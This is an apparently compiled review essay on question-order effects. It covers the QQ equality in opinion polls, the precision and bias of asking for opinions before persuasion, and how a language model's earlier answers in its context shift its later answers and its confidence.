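In the 1997 poll, among people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 22.1 per cent answered the two differently when Clinton came first and 22.5 per cent when Gore did. The polls on Gingrich and Dole and on racial hostility also satisfied the equality, to within 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points. A poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame missed it by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model should fail there, because Gallup gave background information about each player before asking about him, and that information could also change the second answer.

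Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, extended the test to 72 datasets, mostly national surveys of between 651 and 3,006 people, and found that the results closely matched the equality. According to Inside Science, the equality failed, as predicted, when a third question was asked between the two. In *Perceptions of document relevance*, however, two of the four search topics with order effects did not satisfy the equality, possibly because the samples were small.

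#### What satisfying the equality can establish

The equality has no adjustable numbers, so a theory that predicts it deserves some credit. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a review sympathetic to the quantum approach, treats it as a signature of quantum-like structure. But questions without any order effect satisfy it automatically, and so does simple copying, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. In the earlier example, two answers can differ only if the person answers afresh, which has a probability of 0.7, and the fresh answer happens to differ from the first:

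0.7 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.378

The result is the same in either order, although each "yes" rate moves by 9 points.

Simple copying also fails as a general account of human answers because it implies that order effects grow in proportion to the gap between the two first-place rates, and Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* answered their challenge with a broader class of repeat-choice models. Copying can break the equality if people copy one answer more often than the other. If people in the example copied "yes" 40 per cent of the time and "no" only 20 per cent, different answers would have a probability of 0.348 in one order and 0.408 in the other. Kang also proves that a mixture of people who each satisfy the equality satisfies it too, as long as both orders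 have the same mixture. Survey totals could therefore satisfy it even if individuals arrive at their answers in different ways.

Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that essentially any data from a sequence of answers can be modelled with ordinary probability, provided that answering can change the person's state. Order effects rule out models in which people report a fixed belief without changing it. This is the important conclusion for reactivity, and it doesn't depend on quantum theory.

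#### Asking the first question again

A better way to separate the accounts is to ask about A, then B, then A again. In the drawing with lines 45 degrees apart, someone who says "yes" to Clinton and then answers the question about Gore has only a 50 per cent chance of saying "yes" to Clinton again, because the second answer erases the effect of the first. Someone who remembers the first answer and wants to be consistent would nearly always repeat it. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* describes such repetition as typical of people. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, point out that the projection model cannot produce both this repetition and order effects, so they use more general quantum models.

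Busemeyer and Wang ran this test with 325 people on 12 sets of issues (*Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, 2017). They report that the results support the quantum prediction that the repeated answer becomes uncertain. People who forgot their first answer or gave it carelessly would also sometimes change it, so how often people change an answer is more informative than whether they ever do.

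### A test on a language model

Kang applied the QQ equality to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect. The test used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old opinion surveys. For each pair, Kang asked one question and recorded the probability of each possible answer. Kang then made two copies of the conversation, inserted a different answer into each as the model's own reply, and asked the other question in both. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that followed it gave the probability of every combination, including those the model would rarely produce by itself.

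With a tolerance of 0.02, five of the 18 pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. We can learn little about the mechanism from these results, because the model's answers were nearly deterministic. In 17 pairs, one answer had a probability above 99 per cent in more than half of the measurements. This was still true of seven of the eight pairs tested when Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent from a given year.

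One pair of questions satisfied the equality in an uninformative way. In one order, the model said "yes" to both questions with a probability of 39 per cent and "no" to both with a probability of 61 per cent. In the other order, it always said "no" to both. The equality held because the model's two answers matched every time in both orders, even though the "yes" rate for each question differed by 39 percentage points between orders. A model that always copied its first answer would produce these figures, but so could other mechanisms that produce nearly deterministic answers.

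The labels of the answers also affected the results. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to reply with the letter A or B, and Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters. For one pair from a 1997 survey, the probability that the model answered the two questions differently was 0.56 lower in the first order than in the second under one assignment, and 0.92 higher under the other. The average difference, 0.18, is far from both results. For four pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the model satisfied the equality.

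Kang draws no conclusion about whether the model is "quantum-like", and one small model cannot represent other language models. Answers in human surveys vary because people differ, and sampling one model many times does not reproduce that variation. For a nearly deterministic model, log-odds are a more sensitive measure of carry-over than the QQ equality. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 99.9 to 99 per cent lowers the log-odds by 2.3 but barely affects the QQ equality.

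## Asking for an opinion before and after persuasion

Researchers who test whether a message persuades people often ask for their opinions before and after they see it. Asking beforehand makes the estimated effect much more precise, but it may also change how people respond to the message. In the largest experiments on this problem, asking beforehand reduced the estimated effects by about a fifth on average. Whether that matters depends on the sample size and what the researcher wants to know.

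### What the first answer adds

Suppose 400 people take part in an experiment, and a random half read a message in favour of a carbon tax. Everyone then rates the tax from 0 to 10. This is a post-only design. People's views already differ widely before the experiment, so chance may put more supporters of the tax in one half than in the other, and the researcher can't tell this imbalance apart from an effect of the message. If the ratings have a standard deviation of σ and N people take part, the standard error of the estimated effect is 2σ/√N. With σ = 2 and N = 400, that is 0.20 points.

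If everyone has also rated the tax beforehand, the researcher can compare people who started from similar positions. Let ρ be the correlation between the first and second ratings. The standard error then becomes:

SE = (2σ/√N) × √(1 − ρ²)

A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between the first and second ratings reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.17, a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.12, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. At 0.8, 144 people give as precise an estimate as 400 would in a post-only design. These figures assume that the researcher adjusts for the first rating in a regression. Subtracting the first rating from the second instead multiplies the standard error by √(2(1 − ρ)), so the result is less precise than ignoring the first rating if ρ is below 0.5.

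In a within-subject design, everyone sees both versions of a message or question, half in each order. The gain in precision can be larger because each person serves as their own comparison. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the standard error from the variance of the difference between a person's two answers, which is the sum of the answers' variances minus twice their covariance. If both answers have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the standard error is √((1 − ρ)/2) times that of a post-only design, or half as large when ρ is 0.5.

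### Anchoring or sensitisation

Researchers worry that asking for an opinion before the message could bias the measured effect in either direction. People may stick to their first answer because they feel committed to it or want to look consistent, which would make the message seem less persuasive than it is. Or the question may alert them to what the message is about, as the antisemitism test might for viewers of *Gentleman's Agreement*, which would make the message seem more persuasive. People who work out what the study is testing may also give the answer they think the researcher wants.

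Small experiments have found effects in both directions. *The reactive effect of pretesting in attitude change research* (1980) describes an experiment in which 203 students had an experience that tended to create negative feelings. A first questionnaire of positive statements slightly counteracted those feelings, but only when the second questionnaire was identical to the first. This suggests that the students were responding to particular questions and had not become more attentive to the whole subject.

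*Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* found the opposite in two experiments, one on statehood for Washington, D.C., and one on negotiating lower drug prices. Persuasive messages had larger effects when people rated the policy repeatedly. One explanation is that a second question gives people a chance to revise their answer. The researchers chose these issues partly because public opinion on them was not yet firm, so people may have had little reason to defend their first answer.

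### The 2021 study and its replication

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies, using two student samples and four from online panels that anyone can join. Asking more than once tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much greater precision. They calculated that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people when they are asked only afterwards, but 200 to 600 when they are asked more than once. By the formula for adjusting for a first answer, this range corresponds to correlations between first and later answers of about 0.89 for 200 people and 0.63 for 600.

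One of the six studies used a within-subject design to compare support for spending on "welfare" with support for "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang reanalysed data from 453 of its participants. On a three-point scale, support was 0.289 lower for "welfare" when they used only each person's first answer, and 0.278 lower when they used both. Using both answers reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

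Many researchers adopted repeated questions as a result, and by January 2025, 88 studies had cited the paper solely to justify doing so. But six studies may be too few to detect a modest bias, so Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, 2025). Each person took part in six well-known experiments. For two, chosen at random, they answered only once, and for the other four they answered an extra question near the start of the survey.

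Three of the experiments gave people a message: that foreign aid is about 1 per cent of the federal budget, that Democrats favour importing prescription drugs and Republicans oppose it, or that genetically modified crops have benefits or risks. The other three compared two versions of a question, about "assistance to the poor" or "welfare", about affirmative action for women or for racial minorities, and about a clinic for opioid addiction two miles or a quarter of a mile away. The table shows how much larger or smaller each effect was with repeated questions than with a single question. AmeriSpeak recruits its members by random sampling, while people sign themselves up for Prolific and Lucid.

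| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | −26% | −39% | −12% |
| Drug imports | −56% | −25% | −30% |
| Genetically modified crops | −20% | −10% | −14% |
| Help for the poor | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action | −17% | −43% | −15% |
| Opioid clinic | −11% | +77% | +8% |

Few of these differences are statistically significant individually, but 16 of the 18 are negative. The average reduction is 20 per cent, with a confidence interval from 11.5 to 28.5 per cent. For example, AmeriSpeak members who learned how little the government spends on foreign aid became 0.89 points more supportive, on a scale from 0 to 10, if they had not given their opinion beforehand, and 0.65 points more supportive if they had.

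The three experiments with messages give the clearest evidence of reactivity, because they added only an earlier request for people's opinion. The average reduction in these experiments was 21 per cent. In the other three, the earlier question also contained the alternative wording, so people may have reacted to that wording rather than to having answered before.

#### What might cause the reduction

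If people hold to an answer because they remember it, the reduction should be largest when the two questions are close together. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance and found that the reduction was, if anything, very slightly larger when the questions were further apart. Most people finished the survey in five to ten minutes, so this is weak evidence about gaps of days or weeks. People who answered many surveys were affected about as much as people who answered few.

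Jordan and colleagues also asked participants in the message experiments whether their view had changed during the survey. Half of those whose answer had changed said that it hadn't. Repeated questions reduced the messages' effect by 54 per cent among people who judged their own change correctly, and by 2 per cent among the rest. This would fit a wish to be consistent, since people have to remember their first answer to stick to it. But people whom the message moved were more likely to misjudge their change, so the accurate group excludes many of those who were persuaded. That alone could produce the same pattern, and Jordan and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

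Simple copying, in which people sometimes repeat their earlier answer, would also produce a reduction of this size. If a message would raise everyone's rating of the carbon tax by 1 point, but one person in five repeats their first rating, the average rise is 0.8 points. We can't tell from the figures whether those people were unpersuaded or changed their minds but reported their old view.

### Carry-over that differs between the two orders

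In a within-subject design, an earlier answer can affect later answers without biasing the result, as long as it does so equally in both orders. Liu and Zhang prove that averaging the two rounds gives:

average estimate = τ + δ/2

Here τ is the true effect and δ is the carry-over gap, which is the average carry-over among people who saw the comparison version first minus the average among those who saw the treatment first.

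Suppose people rate a "carbon fee" at 6 and a "carbon tax" at 5 when they see only one of the two terms, so the true effect of saying "fee" is 1 point. If people instead rate both terms, some in each order, and the first question raises every second answer by 0.2, the increase cancels out and the estimate is still 1. But if people shift their second answer towards their first to be consistent, the second-round rating of the fee falls to 5.8 and that of the tax rises to 5.2. The effect in the second round is then only 0.6, and the average of the two rounds is 0.8, so using both orders does not remove this bias.

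Researchers often check whether the effect differs between the two rounds, and combine them if the difference isn't significant. Liu and Zhang show that this check is weak. In the study of welfare spending, the sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.20 points, but a carry-over gap had to be 0.34 points to be detected as reliably. When they added an artificial gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers in one order, the check did not detect it. Using the check to decide whether to combine the rounds also makes the reported confidence intervals too narrow. With a gap of 0.19 points, a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the true effect only 43 per cent of the time.

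Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that would make a significant result non-significant is 2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) times the estimate. For t = 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimate. In eight papers they examined, the average gap was 0.35 times the estimate, while the average gap needed to overturn the result was 1.17 times the estimate. The direction of these effects therefore seems reliable, although their size may be wrong.

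This analysis doesn't cover experiments that ask everyone the same question before a single message. Liu and Zhang suggest that the first question may have the same average effect on people who see the message and people who don't. If so, its effect would cancel out when the two groups are compared. The 21 per cent reduction in Jordan and colleagues' message experiments is evidence against this.

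### When a small bias is worth accepting

A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if it varies less from sample to sample. The usual measure combines the two kinds of error:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Jordan and colleagues simulated an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They assumed that repeated questions reduce the estimate by 20 per cent and the standard error by half, close to the median reductions they had found. On the carbon-tax scale, where σ = 2, the true effect is 0.40 points and the bias is −0.08 points. The table extends their example to a third sample size.

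| People | Design | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | After only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 52% |
| 400 | Before and after | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 89% |
| 1,600 | After only | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 98% |
| 1,600 | Before and after | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.09 | over 99% |
| 6,400 | After only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | over 99% |
| 6,400 | Before and after | 0.32 | 0.025 | 0.08 | over 99% |

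With 400 people, asking beforehand is clearly better, because asking only afterward would miss the effect almost half the time. With 6,400, both designs will detect the effect. But a larger sample shrinks the standard error without shrinking the bias, so asking both times will usually give a confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.37, which excludes the true value.

The designs have the same typical error when N = 75/d², where d is the true effect in standard deviations. This is about 1,900 people for an effect of 0.2 and 300 for an effect of 0.5. In experiments with messages, the errors are equal at a smaller sample size because asking beforehand helped less. It reduced the estimated effect by a median of 25 per cent and the standard error by a median of 41 per cent, so for a true effect of 0.2 the errors are equal at about 1,000 people.

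Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions as the default, because most effects in social science are small and researchers usually want to know whether an effect exists and in which direction. They make exceptions for large experiments meant to measure the exact size of a strong effect, and for very sensitive topics, where repeating a question could increase the pressure to give an acceptable answer. They also suggest putting unrelated questions between the two measurements where there is room. A later version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends repeated questions for "many" applications, while the draft said "most".

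A researcher can't safely correct the bias by dividing every estimate by 0.8, because the reduction may vary with the topic. But if the reduction is proportionally the same for two messages, the more persuasive one will still have the larger estimated effect.

### Attitudes as networks

One theory predicts that asking people for an opinion can make that opinion harder to change, even if they have no wish to be consistent. *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020), by Han van der Maas and colleagues, represents an attitude as an Ising network, a model physicists developed for magnets. The elements of the network are a person's separate beliefs and feelings about an issue, such as "a carbon tax cuts emissions" or "it hurts rural drivers". Each can favour or oppose the tax, and connected elements tend to line up, more strongly the more attention the person pays to the issue.

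A standard simplification of an Ising network shows what follows. Let m be the overall attitude, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), h the balance of information the person has received, and A the amount of attention. The attitude settles where:

m = tanh[A × (m + h)]

The function tanh converts any number into a value between −1 and +1. The table shows the result for someone whose initial information slightly favours the tax and who then reads arguments against it.

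| Balance of information | Attitude with low attention (A = 0.5) | Attitude with high attention (A = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.87 |
| −0.3 | −0.28 | −0.99 |

The attitude follows the information gradually when a person pays little attention, but with a lot of attention it barely moves at first, because its elements hold each other in place, and then it flips. *Unfreezing attitudes* applies this to persuasion experiments. A question about the tax draws attention to it and "freezes" the network, so a message that would otherwise have worked has little effect. In the simplified equation, however, a strong enough message has a larger effect on the attentive person, so the theory could accommodate a question increasing the message's effect as well as reducing it.

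A question after the message might also freeze the new attitude and help it last. *Unfreezing attitudes* proposes an experiment with seven groups to test both ideas. It adds three groups to Solomon's four. One is asked the first question much earlier, to see whether the extra attention fades. Another is asked the final question after a delay, and the third is asked it both immediately after the message and again later.

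The reduction that Jordan and colleagues found fits the theory, but copying and the wish for consistency would explain it equally well. The theory also predicts that a first question will make people's views more extreme before they see any message. The experiments on repeated opinions found little sign of this after only one or two answers. This prediction depends on a link between involvement and extreme views, and Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues (2025) say in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* that nobody had studied that link systematically before them.

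### Studies of persuasion by AI

Some experiments on AI and persuasion also ask for opinions beforehand. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), which studied how search results and AI-generated podcasts influence views on controversial topics, measured people's attitudes at the start, after the first medium and after the second. The middle rating helps separate the effects of the two media. But like other interim judgements, it could make people more or less responsive to the second medium. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning some participants to skip the middle rating.

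An AI system that tailors its arguments to people's views must first ask what those views are. *When Information Affects Attitudes* used language models to ask people about a deeply held attitude and the belief most central to it. It then randomly assigned a third of them to receive a factual argument against that belief, a third to receive an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, and a third to receive a placebo. Arguments against the central belief changed attitudes more, and for longer. Everyone had stated their views beforehand, so any effect of doing so cancels out of this comparison if it was equal across conditions. But stating a belief might make people defend it more firmly against a direct argument, in which case the comparison would understate the advantage of targeting.

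The 20 per cent reduction may not apply to studies of persuasion by chatbots. Jordan and colleagues used brief messages and changes of wording, whereas someone talking to a chatbot may explain and defend a view over several turns. A large trial could measure the effect of the numerical first rating directly by omitting it for some participants, chosen at random, while still letting the chatbot ask what they believe.

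## A language model's own answers in its context

A language model's earlier answers usually stay in its context word for word, so they can affect its later answers even if it has no other memory and no wish to be consistent. When a question is repeated, having the earlier answer in context usually makes the model give it again. When the model is asked a different question, an earlier answer can shift its response in either direction.

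### How an earlier answer reaches a later one

Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" when a user asks whether the country should tax carbon emissions, and the user then asks whether petrol is too cheap. The software adds the "yes" and the new question to the context. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. How much a head copies from token j depends on a weight:

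weight(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k))

Here s(j) is a score for how relevant token j is to the current token, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Heads can therefore copy information from the "yes" into the tokens of the petrol question. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the activations at the end of the context, so these probabilities would generally be different if the earlier answer had been "no".

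The model would compute the same probabilities if a researcher had typed the "yes" into its turn, because the context would be identical. Researchers can therefore insert whichever answer they want to study, or hide the one the model gave.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues ran their experiment with visible and hidden answers mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, using 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Before giving its final answer, the model read advice, supposedly from another language model, that agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it, or was itself hidden. The prompt put the adviser's accuracy at a figure between 50 and 100 per cent. There was no real adviser, so the researchers could pair any advice with any stated accuracy.

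| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12 per cent is calculated from the other figures in its column. These baseline changes reflect only sampling and small differences in wording, and they disappeared when the model could see its first answer. A researcher who asked twice in one conversation would have found perfect agreement, even though about one answer in eight was unstable.

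Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on average. A rise from 0.75 to 0.96, for example, changes the odds from 3:1 to 24:1. That would be the right response to agreement from an independent adviser who is correct eight times out of nine, but the model had only seen its own answer. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

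The model also overreacted to disagreement. When its answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence after opposing advice 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify, but it gave roughly the right weight to supporting advice. If the opposing adviser was 60 per cent accurate, the model should have switched answers only when its confidence was below 0.6, but it switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.92. When its answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out, and its confidence after opposing advice was only 0.09 too high on average. A test that used only visible answers could therefore make the model seem to weigh evidence fairly well.

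These confidence figures come from the model's probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that confidence stated in words reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities follow the evidence and correctness more closely. The measured effect of a visible answer might therefore be different if the model were asked how sure it is.

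#### Results in other models

The effect also appeared in three other models:

| Model | Fewer changes of answer when the first was visible | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | not available |

GPT-4o's results differed from the averages. Without advice, it changed 35.2 per cent of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7 per cent when they were visible. When the advice disagreed, it changed 87.9 per cent of hidden answers and 83.8 per cent of visible ones, so seeing its own answer barely reduced how often it changed. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, changed its answers more often after agreement than after disagreement, and the researchers did not analyse it further.

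#### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 12B simply copies whatever answer it sees by asking it which of two numbers was even and replacing its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8 per cent. It was therefore still processing the question, though it might copy more when its confidence is lower than on this easy task.

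Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context too. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was shown (17.2 per cent of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2 per cent).

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The model then changed 33.2 per cent of visible answers and 31.3 per cent of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model keeps an answer because the answer is its own. However, this prompt also included a caution, absent from the main experiment, that the other model's accuracy was unknown.

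*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* later compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers attributed to a user. Across six open models, confidence was up to 26 per cent higher when the answer was the model's own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the models' overconfidence.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asked models moral questions and gave them a position they had not preferred. The models committed to it far more often when the prompt described it as their own past judgement. Adding the word "your" raised commitment and removing it lowered commitment, while the phrase "Note that" made no significant difference. The effect was large in older models but much weaker in newer ones, so results from Gemma 3 and GPT-4o may overstate the effect in current models.

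A model could stick to its earlier answers without wanting to be consistent. People who state a view in writing usually defend it later, and a model trained to predict text could learn to continue a speaker's turns in the same way. Labeling who gave the earlier answer would then affect the prediction.

#### Two meanings of choice-supportive bias

Kumaran and colleagues call the effect of a visible answer a choice-supportive bias, but in psychology the term often means remembering or describing a chosen option as better than it was, and a rejected one as worse. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied this second bias in language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. For example, a model that has recommended one medical treatment might overstate its benefits and exaggerate the side effects of the alternative.

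A model may keep its choice while describing both options fairly, so it can have one of these biases without the other. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the distorted descriptions by training models on 2,500 examples. Many of the examples presented the same feature as part of both a chosen and a rejected option. The distortion fell by more than 80 per cent in memory tests and more than 90 per cent in ratings. The researchers did not test whether the training made models more likely to change their answers.

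### Carry-over between different questions

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how answering one question affects the answer to a different one, as in the Gallup polls on Clinton and Gore. The study covered 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. Armstrong chose 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Pairing the questions about each item, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

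The main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as its answer to question A, asked question B, and calculated the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" to B after "yes" to A − log-odds of "yes" to B after "no" to A

If the probability of "yes" to B is 80 per cent after a "yes" to A and 60 per cent after a "no", the coupling is the difference in log-odds, 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. A negative coupling means that a "yes" to A makes a "yes" to B less likely. The two conversations differ only in the token that answers A, so that token must cause the difference in the probability of "yes" to B.

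In 21 of the models, changing the earlier answer moved the probability of the later one by between 0.06 and 0.22 on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it moved by 0.71, and a "yes" always made the next "yes" more likely, which was unusual. In 15 of the 19 models that had received instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, most couplings were negative, meaning that a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely.

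Many of the shifts would not have changed the model's answer. In two-thirds of the pairs tested, the instruction-tuned models, when asked B alone, gave their preferred answer a probability of at least 99 per cent.

#### The commitment direction

Armstrong also studied the effect in the models' activations. For each question, Armstrong took the difference between the activations at the answer token when that token is "Yes" and when it is "No", and called this difference the question's commitment direction. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. Armstrong measured this correlation on entities not used to choose which layer to analyse.

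The timing fits the account of attention given above. Armstrong copied the activations for "Yes" into a conversation that contained "No", one layer at a time. In early layers, this reproduced the whole coupling, because attention had not yet copied the earlier answer to later tokens. In Qwen models, the effect weakened after about 35 to 65 per cent of the layers, when that copying had already happened. In the other families, the decline started sooner and was more gradual.

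Averaging the directions of many questions gives a single shared direction. Armstrong removed this direction across a range of layers by setting the activations along it to their average value in ordinary text. This left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75 per cent. The carry-over therefore seems to depend on something common to many topics, such as a general signal for "yes" or "no".

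Removing the direction impaired the models' performance. Armstrong measured this partly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Perplexity rose by 9 per cent or less in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but fifteenfold in Gemma-2-27B, whose score on a test of general knowledge also fell by 23 percentage points. Most of the damage came from changing the first token of the context, to which many models direct much of their attention. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 per cent in 18 models and by 10 per cent in Gemma-2-27B.

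Even then, some models answered differently when asked a question by itself, with no earlier answer to be consistent with. Qwen3-1.7B reversed 40 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-4B reversed 34 per cent, though 16 of the 19 models reversed at most 10 per cent. The shared direction is therefore also part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, and "commitment" is too narrow a name for it. Armstrong advises against using the method in practice without first testing it on the intended task.

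#### Why a "yes" can lead to a "no"

Some negative couplings make sense given what the questions mean. A model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But Armstrong found that meaning is only part of the explanation.

Adding a fixed amount of the shared direction at the earlier answer moved the model's answers to some later questions towards "yes" and others towards "no". The shift in a later answer predicted the coupling well in nearly every model tested, but the strength of the earlier answer along the direction did not. The same signal can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how the model uses it when processing the later question.

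Instruction tuning changes this use. In three models without it, 0 to 21 per cent of questions moved in the opposite direction to the signal, compared with 14 to 49 per cent in their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Kang tested with the QQ equality, the figure was 96 per cent.

Changing the instructions at the start of the conversation could also reverse the effect in that model. The share of positive couplings was 12 per cent when the model answered as a survey respondent and 81 per cent when it answered as a helpful assistant. The logical relation between two questions about chess doesn't depend on who is answering, so it cannot explain the reversal. A researcher who measured carry-over with one prompt could be wrong about its direction under another.

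#### Many earlier answers

Models that grade essays or check comments may give dozens of judgements in one conversation. *AMEL* (2026) found that the judgements of 12 models shifted towards the prevailing tone of their earlier answers, even though those answers concerned other topics in the same domain. The average effect was small (0.17 standard deviations) but significant in ten of the models. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Negative answers had about 1.5 times as much effect as positive ones, and even an equal mix of the two made a "no" more likely. The effect was stronger when models were unsure, and weaker in the larger models within a family.

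This pull towards earlier answers contrasts with the mostly negative couplings in Armstrong's survey. The tasks differ in several ways, including whether successive questions are about the same thing, so neither result shows which direction the effect takes in general. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama 3.1 model sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, and did so more often when a conversation stayed on one topic. However, the model's own answers were not the only difference between those conversations.

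### Yielding to other models

In Deutsch and Gerard's version of Asch's line task, students who had written down their own judgement gave in to the group less often. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) ran a similar test on four open models. Each model completed a factual statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is. If its answer was right, the model then read the same wrong answer, such as Rome, from three scripted "agents" and completed the statement again.

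In the main experiment, the model could see its earlier answer. In one variation, "(answer submitted)" replaced it, and in another the model had not answered before. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

| Model | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
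| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the models gave in less often when they could see their earlier answer, and Qwen3.5-4B gave in far less often. Llama gave in more often. One possible reason is that Llama received the other agents' statements in the user's turn of a chat, while the other three models received a plain transcript. A user's message that contradicts a visible earlier answer may look like a correction, which chatbots learn to accept. Testing this would require running all four models in both formats.

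The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. For Qwen3.5-4B, a visible answer reduced yielding by 81 percentage points compared with a hidden one, but by 54 points compared with no earlier answer. The 54-point difference corresponds to reactivity, which is measured against a stance without earlier elicitation. The placeholder for the hidden answer may have made this model more likely to yield, for instance by suggesting that its answer no longer counted. But the version with no earlier answer also worded the final request slightly differently, so neither comparison is perfect. Ni and Zou had planned both variations in advance to study the models' internal activations, and they describe the comparisons of yielding as exploratory.

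### Bias, coherence and persistence

Calling the effect of an earlier answer a bias implies that the answer should have had less influence. In Armstrong's survey, earlier answers should have some influence on later ones even when the answers don't logically exclude each other, because the model is supposed to answer as a randomly selected adult, and each answer is a clue to what that adult thinks.

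Suppose 40 per cent of adults who call chess a sport also call it physically demanding, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't call it a sport. The log-odds are −0.41 and −2.20, so a faithful simulation would have a coupling of 1.79, the difference between them. A coupling of 4 would exaggerate the connection and a coupling of 0 would miss it. Ideally, the people surveyed would answer the two questions on separate occasions, because people's first answers can also influence their second. Armstrong did not compare the models with real respondents, so the couplings measure the strength of the carry-over but not how much of it is excessive.

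When a question is repeated, an earlier answer is useful only if it contains information that the model no longer has. Gemma 3 12B had answered immediately, using only the question it was now rereading, so its earlier answer added no information. Its confidence was well calibrated without that answer in its context and too high with it, so "bias" is a fair description of the effect.

The case of o1-preview is less clear, because it reasons at length before it answers, and its earlier answer was the only record of that reasoning in the second prompt. The model was right about 78 per cent of the time. An earlier answer should add 1.27 to the log-odds, as much as a fresh attempt, if the model's errors on two attempts were independent, and nothing if it made the same errors every time. The true value is probably in between, so some of o1-preview's persistence may have been sensible.

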